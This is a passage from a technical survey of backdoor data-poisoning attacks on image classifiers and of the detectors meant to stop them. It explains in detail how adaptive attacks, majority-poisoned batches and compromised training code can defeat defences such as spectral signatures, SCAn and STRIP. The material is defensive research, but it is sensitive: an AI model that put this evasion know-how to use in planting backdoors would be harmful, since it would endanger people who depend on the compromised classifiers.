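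Qi and colleagues generalised the idea in two adaptive attacks, one that blends a faint picture over the whole image and one that uses small patches. In both, some triggered pictures, from any class, keep their correct labels. These pictures counter both of the causes they propose for separation, because a network that treats the trigger as an overwhelming signal, or as a shortcut that makes the rest of the picture irrelevant, will misclassify them. The triggers in the training set are also weaker and more varied than the one the attacker uses later. The variety is meant to keep the poisoned pictures from forming a tight cluster, and the stronger trigger at test time makes up for some of the attack's lost reliability.

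Qi and colleagues compared these attacks with ordinary ones on CIFAR-10. Each attack used 150 relabelled pictures, about 3% of the target class, and the results are averages over three runs. For each defence, the table shows the share of poisoned pictures it removed, followed in brackets by the attack success rate after retraining.

| Attack | Attack success, no defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
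|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 99.9% | 98.0% (1.3%) | 100.0% (1.1%) | 99.1% (1.0%) | 100.0% (0.8%) |
| Ordinary blend | 89.0% | 53.8% (58.6%) | 0.0% (87.8%) | 0.0% (87.8%) | 96.4% (5.7%) |
| Targeted contamination | 96.5% | 62.9% (96.4%) | 33.1% (65.2%) | 100.0% (0.5%) | 100.0% (1.7%) |
| Adaptive blend | 76.5% | 13.3% (62.0%) | 0.0% (76.0%) | 0.0% (78.2%) | 6.9% (69.0%) |
| Adaptive patch | 97.5% | 10.0% (93.1%) | 0.0% (97.5%) | 0.0% (97.5%) | 0.0% (94.8%) |

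Targeted contamination got past the two filters from 2018 but not the two later ones. The 33.1% for activation clustering probably means that it caught nearly all the poison in one run and none in the other two, since that would give a success rate close to the 65.2% observed. The spectral filter removed 94 of the 150 pictures, but the remaining 56 were enough to reinstall the backdoor.

All four defences failed against the adaptive attacks. If anything, the comparison favoured the defences, because Qi and colleagues ran each one with and without data augmentation (random flips and crops during training) and reported the better result. The spectral filter removed more poison than random choice would have (about 4%), so the adaptive images were slightly unusual, but not enough for the defence to succeed.

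Several controls show that evading detection depends largely on the correctly labelled pictures. When Qi and colleagues used the same patches without these pictures, SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the poison and SCAn removed 92.0%, compared with none when the pictures were included. Varying the triggers alone was not enough, as SPECTRE then removed 67.3% of the poison in the blended attack. Using less poison was not enough either, as SPECTRE still removed 84% in an ordinary blended attack with only 50 relabelled pictures.

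The results on other datasets are more mixed. On GTSRB, SPECTRE removed none of the poison from the adaptive attacks, an ordinary blended attack or targeted contamination, so this failure is little evidence that the adaptive design helps evade it. The spectral filter caught 43% of the poison in the adaptive blend attack and 74% in the adaptive patch attack there, but it also discarded 18% and 25% of the clean pictures, respectively. The contrast is clearer on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, where SPECTRE removed all the poison in the ordinary attacks and none in the adaptive ones.

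Blending did not make poisoned and clean activations identical. Qi and colleagues, knowing which were which, fitted a linear boundary between them and still found a difference, although a much smaller one than in ordinary attacks. The detectors had to look for that difference without that information. A better unsupervised method might find it, or perhaps only a defender with examples of the poison could.

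The adaptive attacks are tailored to one kind of defence. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a trigger from the trained network, reduced the success rate of the adaptive patch attack to 2.2%. Retraining the network on clean pictures, guided by a partly repaired copy, reduced the success rate of the adaptive blend attack to 9.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 91.6% to 81.2%.

### What blending costs the attacker

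Keeping correct labels on some triggered pictures weakens the link the attacker is trying to create. Qi and colleagues measured this by fixing the number of relabelled pictures in the blended attack at 150 and varying the number of correctly labelled triggered pictures.

| Correctly labelled triggered pictures | Attack success, no defence | Poison removed by SPECTRE | Attack success after SPECTRE |
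|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 300 | 65.6% | 0.0% | 57.9% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0.0% | 62.8% |

Blending helps the attacker only until the detector stops working. After that, each additional correctly labelled picture weakens the attack and adds no protection against SPECTRE. Differences of a few points between the two success rates are probably noise, since in the last row the attack succeeded more often after filtering.

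The drop in attack success varied widely between settings. On CIFAR-10, the adaptive patch attack succeeded 97.5% of the time, against 99.9% for an ordinary patch. The rates were 63.1% against 99.5% on GTSRB, and 85.7% against 98.3% on Imagenette. For blend attacks on Imagenette, success fell from 93.1% to 60.8% with the adaptive version. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) combined correct labels with partial triggers on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. One such attack succeeded 69.7% of the time on CIFAR-10, where a plain patch reached 99.8%, but 100% of the time on GTSRB. These attacks used more poison than Qi and colleagues' did, which may explain why success did not drop on GTSRB.

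Blending also limits how much poison the attacker can use. When Qi and colleagues raised the number of relabelled pictures to 1,000, the concealment became much worse, because the network saw the trigger often enough to learn it as a strong signal despite the correctly labelled examples. The attack therefore needs enough poison to plant the backdoor but not so much that it stands out.

The attacker faces the same trade-off after deployment. STRIP screens an input by overlaying other pictures on it and checking whether the predicted label stays the same, since a strong trigger will keep forcing that label. With two strong patches, the adaptive patch attack succeeded 97.5% of the time, but STRIP caught 99.0% of the triggered inputs. Weaker patches lowered detection to 35.0% and success to 59.7%. A single patch lowered detection to 5.3%, below the 10% of clean pictures that STRIP flagged by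 mistake, but succeeded only 25.6% of the time.

Whether a 60% success rate is enough depends on the target. It would be enough for an attacker who can submit pictures repeatedly at no risk, but one who gets a single attempt at an access gate would probably prefer a more reliable backdoor, even if it is more visible.

### Triggers that are ordinary features

Outlier detection may fail even when the attacker does not try to hide the poison. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* argues that a trigger is another feature of the data, so no detector can distinguish triggers from natural features in general. Methods from robust statistics can identify outliers because they assume something about the clean data, for example that it is roughly Gaussian. Nobody has a comparable description of natural photographs, so a rare pattern that goes with one label could come from an attack or occur naturally.

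The researchers illustrated this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, by pasting hats onto some of the cat pictures. The labels stayed correct and the pictures were fairly plausible, but the trained network tended to classify other things with hats as cats. An attacker may not need to alter the data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and earlier work found that antlers have a similar effect for the deer class in CIFAR-10.

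Later work found more of these natural triggers. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) constructed patterns that worked as triggers on three normally trained ImageNet networks. The patterns also worked on networks with other designs, though one type was slightly less effective on some of them. This suggests that the dataset is an important cause of natural triggers. In *Statistical Adversaries*, Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026) searched ImageNet itself for patterns closely tied to particular labels and used statistical controls to discard chance correlations. The remaining patterns changed the predictions of several network designs in predictable ways, although nobody had planted them.

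So a detector that finds an unusual group of pictures has not necessarily found an attacker. This is a bigger problem for cleaning a dataset than for security. Anyone can exploit a natural trigger too, so a defender might reasonably want to know about it. But removing every picture that supports a natural trigger could mean removing the pictures of tennis balls from the tennis-ball class.

The hat and tennis-ball examples do not prove that detectors fail on ordinary attacks. They show that a detector needs an assumption, and *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* sorts the existing ones into four groups:

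- Poisoned and clean pictures have separable activations. Adaptive attacks can break this.
- The trigger has a particular form, such as a small patch. The hat breaks this.
- Poisoned pictures do not help the network classify clean ones. A clean-label attack can break this.
- The clean data contain enough widely shared features for good accuracy, so that training can ignore any rare feature. This seems unrealistic for real datasets, where many useful features are rare.

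In their place, the researchers propose to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define the strength of a feature by counting. Let g(k) be a network's average output on pictures with the feature, when exactly k training pictures contain it. The strength at k is then

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the effect of adding one more such picture. For an attack to work, g has to start low and end high, so its strength must be large somewhere in between. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and a defender would have no reason to prefer removing the attacker's.

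For each experiment, they estimated these strengths by training 100,000 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and measuring how much each training picture affected the prediction for every other. They then removed the highest-scoring 10% of pictures (20% in one case) and retrained. In all eight attacks they tried, the retrained network classified 83% to 85% of triggered pictures correctly, and clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. After the spectral filter, accuracy on triggered pictures was below 14% in the two attacks that relabelled 5% of the pictures. However, an existing filter based on the third assumption in the list did slightly better than the new method in six of the eight attacks.

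The assumption can fail even for an ordinary attack. When 5% of the training set was poisoned with one of the patches, half the data already contained about 1,250 poisoned pictures. The network had learned the trigger fully from these, so one more example changed nothing. The trigger's measured strength was therefore close to zero, and the AUROC was 0.61. Using 30% of the data in each subset raised the AUROC to 0.99, but a defender would have to know to use the smaller subsets. Also, none of the eight attacks hides in activations. Labelling some triggered pictures correctly probably makes the trigger a weaker feature by this definition too, so the method may have trouble with the same attacks that defeat clustering.

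Clean data offer another way to tell planted triggers from natural features. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) is about detectors that inspect a trained network, score each class, and flag a class whose score is an outlier. The score might be, for example, the highest output that any input can produce for that class. A clean class with distinctive natural features can score higher than the backdoor's target class, so the detector may flag the clean class and miss the target.

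Their remedy is to measure what is left after removing each class's own features. In their simplified linear model, the weights for a clean class are a combination of the activation vectors of its training pictures. The weights for the target class also include a contribution from a vector that contains the trigger. If the search for a high output uses only directions perpendicular to all of a class's clean vectors, the best score is zero for a clean class and positive for the target class. Real networks are not linear, and the defender has only a few clean pictures from each class, so the method penalises overlap with the clean features instead of forbidding it.

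A workable definition of a backdoor is then a feature that drives the prediction but does not appear in trusted pictures of the class. A natural trigger such as the tennis ball would appear in those pictures, so it would not count as a backdoor. But a natural feature too rare to appear in a small trusted sample would still look like a planted one.

### Following a picture through the layers

Even if a poisoned picture's activations end up among those of clean pictures from the target class, they start elsewhere. In the network's early layers, the activations of a stop sign with a sticker are still close to those of other stop signs, and they move towards those of speed limit signs only in later layers. Topological evolution dynamics (TED) uses this movement to screen inputs. At every layer, it compares the input with a trusted reference set and records the rank of the nearest reference picture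 that has the input's predicted label. A low rank means that a picture from the predicted class is among the input's closest neighbours.

For example, a genuine speed-limit sign might have the ranks 1, 2, 1, 1 over four layers, and a stop sign with a sticker might have 60, 45, 12, 1. Both end in 1, but the earlier ranks are very different. TED learns normal sequences from the clean reference pictures and flags those that do not fit.

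Mo and colleagues, who include the developers of TED, found that adaptive attacks weaken this signal. TED uses a single model of normal sequences for all classes. Because some classes have more erratic sequences than others, a poisoned picture can be unusual for its predicted class and still fall within the overall range. Their extension, TED-LaST, models normal sequences separately for each class. It also gives more weight to the layers in which a class is most distinct from the rest, because a small deviation there is more informative.

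In tests against Qi and colleagues' attacks, with 200 clean images per class and equal numbers of triggered and clean inputs, TED had an F1 score on CIFAR-10 of 0.69 against the adaptive blend attack and 0.79 against the adaptive patch attack. TED-LaST scored 0.94 and 0.93, STRIP scored 0.08 and 0.02, and SCAn detected no triggered inputs.

The scores for the adaptive blend imply that TED-LaST caught about 93% of triggered pictures and flagged about 6% of clean ones. If 1% of incoming pictures carried a trigger, it would raise more than six false alarms for every correct one.

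TED also needs a fairly large reference set. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), another extension, traces this weakness to the use of ranks without distances. With many dimensions and few reference pictures, a poisoned activation may lie far from all of them and still get the best possible rank, because the nearest one belongs to the target class. TED++ measures how far apart neighbouring clean pictures are at each layer and draws a tube of about that width around each class. An input outside the tube gets the worst rank, whichever class its neighbours belong to. SLOF makes a similar correction by comparing a picture's distance to its neighbours with the spacing among those neighbours.

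The table shows AUROCs on CIFAR-10 with five clean pictures per class for TED and TED++. Of the other two detectors, SCALE-UP amplifies the input's pixel values and IBD-PSC amplifies the network's internal values. Both then check whether the prediction stays the same.

| Detector | Adaptive blend | Adaptive patch | Targeted contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.910 | 0.821 | 0.460 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.755 | 0.796 | 0.600 |
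| IBD-PSC | 0.859 | 0.886 | 0.834 |
| TED | 0.623 | 0.864 | 0.686 |
| TED++ | 0.931 | 0.996 | 1.000 |

With two clean pictures per class, TED++ still had AUROCs of 0.94 or higher on all three attacks. Its AUROCs with two pictures were lower on GTSRB, at 0.87 for the adaptive blend and 0.84 for targeted contamination. Both adaptive attacks succeeded about 87% of the time on CIFAR-10, so the detectors were not just catching weak backdoors.

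Le and colleagues take these results as evidence against Qi and colleagues' conclusion that latent separability can fail, but the two groups tested different tasks. Qi and colleagues tried to find the poisoned pictures in a training set, where the triggers are deliberately weak. TED++ screens inputs after deployment, where the attacker uses the full trigger, and the stronger signal should be easier to detect. In Qi and colleagues' own tests, STRIP caught 21.3% of the adaptive patch pictures in the training set and 99.9% of the triggered inputs at test time. An adaptive attack can therefore get through training-set cleaning and still be vulnerable to screening, so a defender who can do both benefits from doing so.

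The evidence for the layer-following methods also has gaps. TED-LaST and TED++ share two researchers, so their results are not independent. Neither paper reports a test against adversarial embedding or the MMD penalty, in which the attacker shapes the activations directly. Le and colleagues write that nobody has yet built an attack whose poisoned pictures are perfectly inseparable from clean ones, but their comparison omits the attacks that come closest. Xia and colleagues matched poisoned and clean pictures at three layers with almost no loss of attack strength. A detector that follows every layer would force an attacker to match them at every layer, and whether this is possible with a similarly small loss is still an open question.

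## What happens when much of the batch is poisoned

An attacker who cannot bring the activations of poisoned images closer to those of clean images may be able to change how many poisoned images are in the batch. If most of the batch is poisoned and the detector has no trusted images for comparison, the clean images are the outliers.

### Where the scores cross

In the derivation of the spectral signature, the pooled mean lies ε|Δ| from the clean mean and (1−ε)|Δ| from the poisoned mean, where Δ is the difference between the two. The 2018 filter squares these distances along its top direction v. Suppose that v points along Δ and that both groups vary equally along it. The average poisoned score then exceeds the average clean score by

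(1−ε)²|Δ|² − ε²|Δ|² = (1−2ε)|Δ|².

This gap shrinks steadily as ε grows and reaches zero when half the pool is poisoned, which is the limit of the guarantee that Tran and colleagues proved. Above half, the gap is negative, so the filter removes clean images first.

When a fraction ε of the batch is poisoned, the poison adds variance ε(1−ε)|Δ|², which is largest at ε = 1/2 and has the same value at ε and 1−ε. The filter can therefore find the right direction as easily with 90% poison as with 10%, but at 90% the clean pictures get the higher outlier scores. At ε = 1 the added variance is zero, because there are no clean pictures for the poisoned ones to differ from.

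The table gives these quantities in units of |Δ|². The last column is the AUROC for two Gaussian groups whose means are 6 standard deviations apart. This is very nearly Φ((1−2ε) × 6/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Pool fraction ε | Clean squared distance | Poisoned squared distance | Extra variance | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.96 |
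| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 62.5% | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

The change is more abrupt when the groups are further apart. With means 12 standard deviations apart, the AUROC at 62.5% poisoned falls from 0.14 to 0.02. Strong triggers are the easiest to detect when poisoned images are a minority of the batch, but they also reverse the detector's ranking most completely when poisoned images are the majority.

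### Forty poisoned pictures in a batch of 64

Suppose a service screens incoming pictures in batches of 64 and computes the mean and top direction of each batch. If an attacker gets 40 triggered pictures into one batch, ε is 0.625. The squared distance from the batch mean is then 0.39 for the clean pictures and 0.14 for the poisoned ones.

If the service rejects the 16 highest-scoring pictures, nearly all of them will be clean, and the poisoned share of the remaining pictures rises from 62.5% to about 83% (40 of 48). Recomputing the statistics and filtering again makes things worse, because the squared distances are then 0.69 for clean pictures and 0.03 for poisoned ones. Knowing the true number of poisoned pictures doesn't help either, because the 1.5 rule would reject 60 of the 64, and the four left would probably all be poisoned.

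This calculation treats the 24 clean pictures as one group. A real batch contains several classes, so the service would probably sort the pictures by predicted label first. Sorting helps the attacker, because all the triggered pictures get the same label. With ten equally common classes, only two or three of the 24 clean pictures would share that label, and poison would make up about 94% of the group. In a batch of 64, six triggered pictures would be enough to make up half of their group.

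These figures come from algebra rather than experiments. The experiments described below scored training sets, whole test sets or random batches of training data, not small inference batches with a poisoned majority.

### Masking

A defender who sets a threshold in standard deviations runs into trouble well before one half. The poisoned mean lies (1−ε)|Δ| from the pooled mean, but the poison also raises the variance along Δ to at least ε(1−ε)|Δ|². Dividing the squared distance by the variance gives at most

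(1−ε)²|Δ|² / (ε(1−ε)|Δ|²) = (1−ε)/ε.

This limit doesn't depend on |Δ|, so moving the poison further away doesn't raise it. At ε = 10% the limit is a squared distance of 9, or three standard deviations. A rule that flags anything more than three standard deviations out will therefore miss a tight group of poisoned images that makes up 10% or more of its pool.

For example, if a batch has 57 clean values at 0 and seven poisoned values at 100, the mean is 10.9 and the standard deviation is 31.2, so the poisoned values are only 2.9 standard deviations above the mean. They would still be 2.9 standard deviations above it if they were at a million.

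This effect, called masking, distorts a threshold before it reverses the ranking of the scores. The seven values still have the highest scores, so a defender who removes the top seven catches them all. Robust statistics such as the median can also undo the masking, because the median of the 64 values is 0. But if 33 values are 100 and 31 are 0, the median is 100 and the clean values become the outliers.

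A better estimator alone cannot identify the poisoned images. If 60% of a pool's activations lie in one place and 40% in another, the data look the same whichever group is poisoned. To identify the poisoned group, the defender needs an assumption about the groups' sizes or information from outside the pool, such as clean images or the network's behaviour.

### What "10% poison" means

An attacker who poisons a small share of a training set can still fill half of a class. Let r be the poisoning rate. With ten balanced classes, and poison relabelled from the other nine, the target class contains a tenth of the training set in clean pictures plus the poison, so

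ε = r/(r + 0.1).

With ten balanced classes, a poisoning rate of r makes the poisoned share of the target class ε = r/(r + 0.1), so Tamang's rates of 1%, 5% and 10% became 9%, 33% and 50% of that class. With C balanced classes, 1/C replaces 0.1, and the poison reaches half of the class when r = 1/C, which is 0.5% for 200 classes and 0.1% for 1,000. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned pictures already belong to the target class, so ε = C × r, and a 5% rate fills half of the class when there are ten classes.

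Published poisoning rates are hard to compare because researchers measure them against different totals. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2024), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-Based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, report the poisoned share of the target class. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, report the poisoned share of the whole training set. Huang and colleagues do the same in their work on CLIP, and their rates can't be converted to a share of a class because CLIP has no classes.

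| Work | "10%" is a share of | Pool fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | the clean pictures in the target class | 9% |
| Guo and colleagues | the target class, poison included | 10% |
| Yuan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | the training set | about 50% |
| Yuan and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | the training set | about 95% |
| Huang and colleagues, CLIP | the training set, scored in random batches | about 10% |

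### Too little poison

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, tested detectors on CIFAR-10 at five poisoning rates from 1% to 10%. They describe both spectral signatures and activation clustering as quite sensitive to the rate. This makes sense because relabelled poison grows from 9% to 50% of the target class over that range. Even at 1%, most of the attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time.

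When Yuan and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate to 0.5%, or about 5% of the target class, activation clustering and SCAn caught almost none of the poison. At low poisoning rates, SCAn often fails at the first step, identifying the target class. In a test on 120 backdoored networks, it identified the class correctly less than 20% of the time when the poisoning rate was 1%.

Guo and colleagues attribute the weakness of activation clustering to k-means, which handles clusters of very different sizes badly. K-means chooses the split that most reduces the average squared distance to the nearest centre. Separating the poison reduces it by ε(1−ε)|Δ|². Cutting a clean Gaussian group in half along its widest direction reduces it by about 0.64s², where s is the standard deviation in that direction. Separating the poison is the better split only if

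|Δ|² > 0.64s²/(ε(1−ε)).

When 30% of the pictures are poisoned, k-means separates them from the clean ones only if the two groups are at least 1.7 within-group standard deviations apart. When 5% are poisoned, the distance must be at least 3.7. Below these distances, k-means gets a tighter fit by splitting the clean pictures in two, even if a reader could see the poisoned group on a plot. These figures don't account for the dimension reduction that activation clustering applies first.

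### Too much poison

At a 10% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, activation clustering caught no poison in any of Yuan and colleagues' ten attacks with a single target class. In seven of the ten, it flagged nothing. A class that is half poison splits into two clusters of similar size, and the size rule classifies such a class as clean.

Another of their experiments shows that the pool fraction matters here more than the poisoning rate. They kept the number of poisoned pictures at 5,000 but spread them over five target classes, or about 17% of each. Activation clustering then caught between 80% and 99.7% of the poison for four different triggers. (SCAn caught none, because half of the classes were infected.)

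The spectral filter's results were erratic when about half of the target class was poisoned. Going by the reported rates, it removed about 1,420 pictures, roughly 15% of the class, in each of three attacks. About 1,400 of these were poisoned when the trigger was a faint blended picture, but only about two were when it was a low-frequency pattern. In a clean-label attack that put a faint wave pattern on half of the class, the filter removed about 750 clean pictures and no poisoned ones. This instability is expected from the algebra, because when exactly half of the class is poisoned, the clean and poisoned groups are equally far from the pooled mean, and whichever is more spread out along v gets the highest scores.

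On Tiny ImageNet, a 10% poisoning rate puts about 10,000 poisoned pictures in a class with about 450 clean ones, so the poisoned share of the class is far above one half. For the blended trigger, the rates that Yuan and colleagues report imply that the filter removed over 90% of the clean pictures in the class and 11% of the poisoned ones. The low-frequency pattern gave much the same result. With an ordinary patch, the gap was smaller, and the filter removed about 36% of the clean pictures and 14% of the poisoned ones. With a trigger that works only on one source class, it removed a larger share of the poisoned pictures than of the clean ones. When 95% of the class is poisoned (ε = 95%), the poison adds no more variance than it does at 5%, so v may not point along Δ.

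Guo and colleagues varied the pool fraction, training networks on handwritten digits with 16 fractions up to 55%. They counted only attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time. Activation clustering worked best between 20% and 30% and could not detect poison below 10%. SCAn did well at most fractions below 50%. Above 50%, the AUROC of both methods on the target class fell to zero, which means their scores were reversed. Both methods also did worse at the lowest and highest fractions in a test on road signs, and neither worked on faces at 55%. The evidence for score reversal covers only fractions between 50% and 55%.

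SCAn fails when the poisoned fraction exceeds one half, which seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues' results on Tiny ImageNet, where it caught all the poison from an ordinary patch without flagging a clean picture. The difference probably lies in how SCAn decides which of the two groups it finds is poisoned. Guo and colleagues chose the smaller group. The version that Yuan and colleagues ran must have chosen the larger one, since the poison outnumbered the clean pictures by more than 20 to 1. It may have made that choice using the ten clean pictures per class that they gave the defender. If so, SCAn can still split the class correctly at these fractions, and it fails only when it assumes that the smaller group is poisoned.

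An AUROC computed over a whole dataset can hide a reversal inside the target class. If a 200-class dataset is 5% poisoned, the clean images in the target class are only about 0.5% of all clean images, so ranking all of them as more suspicious than the poison would lower the overall AUROC by only about 0.005. Huang and colleagues (2023) report overall AUROCs of this kind. For a patch trigger on 200 classes of photographs, the spectral filter's AUROC was 0.997 on the training set but 0.092 on a test set with the same 5% poisoning rate. If the classes were balanced, poison made up about 91% of the target class in both sets. The cause of the difference is unclear, but a defender who had checked the filter only on the training set would have been badly misled.

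### Local density in a crowded batch

Scores based on nearest neighbours can fail when a much smaller fraction of the pool is poisoned, because they depend on whether a picture's closest neighbours are poisoned. Huang and colleagues tested their CLIP detector on a patch trigger at poisoning rates up to 10%, using random batches of 2,048 pairs. The table gives the AUROC of the distance score (k-dist), the two density ratios (SLOF and DAO) and LID.

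| Poisoning rate | Poisoned pairs expected per batch | LID | k-dist | SLOF | DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 0.698 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1% | 20 | 0.003 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 102 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| 10% | 205 | 0.012 | 0.954 | 0.630 | 0.649 |
| 10%, with k = 256 | 205 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first five rows use k = 16. Raising k to 256 restores three of the scores at 10% poisoning, because a neighbourhood of 256 is larger than the poisoned group and must include clean pictures. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop at k = 16 to poisoned neighbours, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the scores still worked at 5%, when a batch already contained about 100 poisoned pairs, more than enough to fill a neighbourhood of 16. Poisoned pictures were probably still more widely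 spaced than clean ones at that rate.

LID is already reversed at 1%, and the larger k doesn't help. The usual way of estimating it suggests why. The estimate is one divided by the average of ln(r_k/r_i), where r_i is the distance to the i-th neighbour and r_k the distance to the last one counted. With k = 4, an isolated poisoned picture might have neighbours at distances 9, 9.5, 10 and 10, which gives a LID of about 26. With two poisoned neighbours close by, the distances might be 1, 1, 10 and 10, which gives a LID of about 0.9. Increasing k to 256 brings in distant clean neighbours along with the nearby poisoned ones, and this mix lowers the estimate most.

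Huang and colleagues argue that poisoning rates of 5% to 10% are unrealistic for data collected from the web, because the estimated cost of poisoning already rises from $10 at 0.01% to about $10,000 at 0.1%. This reasonably justifies k = 16 for cleaning training data, but not for screening, where an attacker can send many triggered pictures at little cost.

Drawing the batch at random also protects the defender. Huang and colleagues tested an attack in which the attacker controls training and penalises high SLOF scores for poisoned pictures, but the detector's AUROC rose from 0.999 to 1.000. They attribute this to the attacker being able to match the density of clean pictures only for particular neighbourhoods, while the defender draws a different batch each time. An attacker who could choose the other pictures in the batch would not have this limitation.

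### Small batches

The number of poisoned pictures in a batch varies by chance, even without any effort by the attacker. Suppose that 5% of the pictures sent to a ten-class network carry a trigger that always works, and that the service screens pictures in random batches of 64. An average batch contains 3.2 triggered pictures and 6.1 clean ones of the target class, so about a third of the pictures with the target label are poisoned. But in about one batch in five, at least half of the pictures with that label are poisoned, and about one batch in 27 contains no triggered pictures. A detector that removes a fixed number of pictures from every batch would make mistakes in both cases.

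Small batches also contain too little data to estimate how activations vary. Tran and colleagues' finite-sample guarantee requires the poisoned fraction ε to be below one quarter and the number of pictures n to be at least of the order of d × log(n)/ε, where d is the length of the activation vector. They don't specify the constant. If it were 1, then with d = 512 and ε = 10% the guarantee would require about 56,000 pictures. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training pictures, and a batch of 64 would be large enough only if d were 1.

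A batch of 64 pictures is too small to estimate the covariance matrix of 512 activations reliably, since the matrix has 131,328 distinct entries. After subtracting the mean, the pictures span at most 63 directions, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 449 others, and ordinary whitening would divide by zero. The estimates in the remaining directions are also unreliable. If clean activations had a true variance of 1 in every direction, the largest sample variance would be about (1 + √(512/64))², or 14.7, according to random-matrix theory. With 5,000 pictures it would be about 1.7. A poisoned group that makes up 5% of the pool at a distance of 6 adds only 1.7 to the variance in its direction, so the group would be very hard to find in a batch of 64.

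Real activations may vary in far fewer than 512 directions, which would make the problem easier, and a defender can reduce the dimensions first. But choosing which directions to keep is already hard for SPECTRE when it uses a whole class, which holds many times more pictures than a batch.

Smaller batches hurt the spectral methods but may help the neighbour-based ones, which need no covariance matrix, as long as poisoned images are rare in the stream the batches come from.

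### Judging a cluster by its effect

Guo and colleagues designed their method, CCA-UD, to work whether the poisoned cluster is the smaller or the larger one. The defender needs the training set, the network trained on it and a small set of clean pictures from every class. For each class:

1. Record the activations of all the pictures and reduce them to two numbers each.
2. Group the pictures with DBSCAN, an algorithm that treats dense regions as clusters and decides for itself how many there are. Flag any picture that belongs to no cluster.
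3. Average the full activations of each cluster, and subtract the average of the clean pictures of that class.
4. Add this difference to the activations of clean pictures from the other classes, and run the rest of the network on the results.
5. Flag the cluster if enough of those pictures switch to the class under inspection.

For example, suppose that the first two of three activations describe what a picture shows and the third responds to the trigger. The clean pictures of the target class average (5, 1, 0) and the poisoned cluster averages (5, 1, 4), so the difference is (0, 0, 4). Adding it to a clean picture of another class, (1, 5, 0), gives (1, 5, 4), and the network responds as if the trigger were present. A cluster of unusual but clean pictures might average (6, 1, 0), and adding its difference, (1, 0, 0), would leave the other picture's label unchanged.

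The decision doesn't depend on cluster size. The test also handles natural subgroups, because a class containing both cats and dogs can form several clusters that each pass.

On handwritten digits, CCA-UD's AUROC was close to 1 for most fractions of poison in the pool, including those above one half. It usually caught more than 95% of the poison and flagged about 5% of the clean pictures, the rate Guo and colleagues had aimed for in setting the threshold. On CIFAR-10, they tested three kinds of attack at fractions from about 10% to 45%. CCA-UD caught 99.6% of the poison on average and flagged 0.2% of the clean pictures, while SCAn caught 77.5% of the poison and Beatrix 67.1%. Beatrix takes its baseline from clean pictures, so it doesn't start flagging clean pictures instead of poison when the poison exceeds one half, and on faces it was nearly perfect even at 55%. It did worse at low fractions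 and with long activation vectors.

CCA-UD still depends on poisoned pictures forming their own clusters. If they share a cluster with clean pictures, the trigger contributes less to the difference computed in step 3. The main experiments include triggers that work on only one class and triggers that warp the whole picture, but not the adaptive attacks by Qi and colleagues, which are designed to prevent clustering.

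The method is also unsuited to small inference batches. Guo and colleagues set DBSCAN to require 20 images within a fixed distance before it recognises a dense region. A batch of 64 spread over ten classes has about six images per class, so the method would leave most of them unclustered and flag them. A lower setting might avoid this, but they report no tests on batches.

Poisoning most of a class has other drawbacks for an attacker who supplies training data. At a 10% rate on CIFAR-10, relabelling makes the target class more than twice as large as any other, and half of its pictures have visibly wrong labels. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) found that adding more poisoned pictures makes a backdoor harder to remove from a network but easier to detect. Its detection tests used a small set of trusted pictures to check whether a network has a backdoor, and did not rank training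 pictures. An attacker could therefore defeat a filter by filling its pool with poisoned pictures and still be caught by a test of the finished network. Filling an inference batch with triggered pictures does not have these drawbacks, because the pictures arrive after training and leave the network unchanged.

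## Backdoors planted without poisoned images in the training set

The attacks in the last two sections leave poisoned images in the training set, where a detector can score them, even if they are well hidden or very numerous. An attacker can also plant a backdoor while every stored image stays clean and correctly labelled, even if the victim designed the network and trained it on their own machines. The attacker only needs to control some of the software used in training, such as the code that loads the images or computes the loss.

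A filter that ranks stored pictures has nothing to find when none of them are poisoned. In the covariance identity behind spectral signatures, poisoned pictures add ε(1−ε)|Δ|² to the variance. This term is zero when the poisoned fraction ε is zero, however far the trigger would move a picture's activations. The 2018 spectral signatures filter would discard only clean pictures, and if the defender then retrained with the same compromised software, the backdoor would come back.

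### Choosing which genuine pictures share a batch

Networks learn by stochastic gradient descent. The training program takes a small batch of images, computes the gradient of the error (the direction of weight change that increases it fastest), moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, and repeats with the next batch. The method relies on the batches being random samples of the training set, but few training programs check this.

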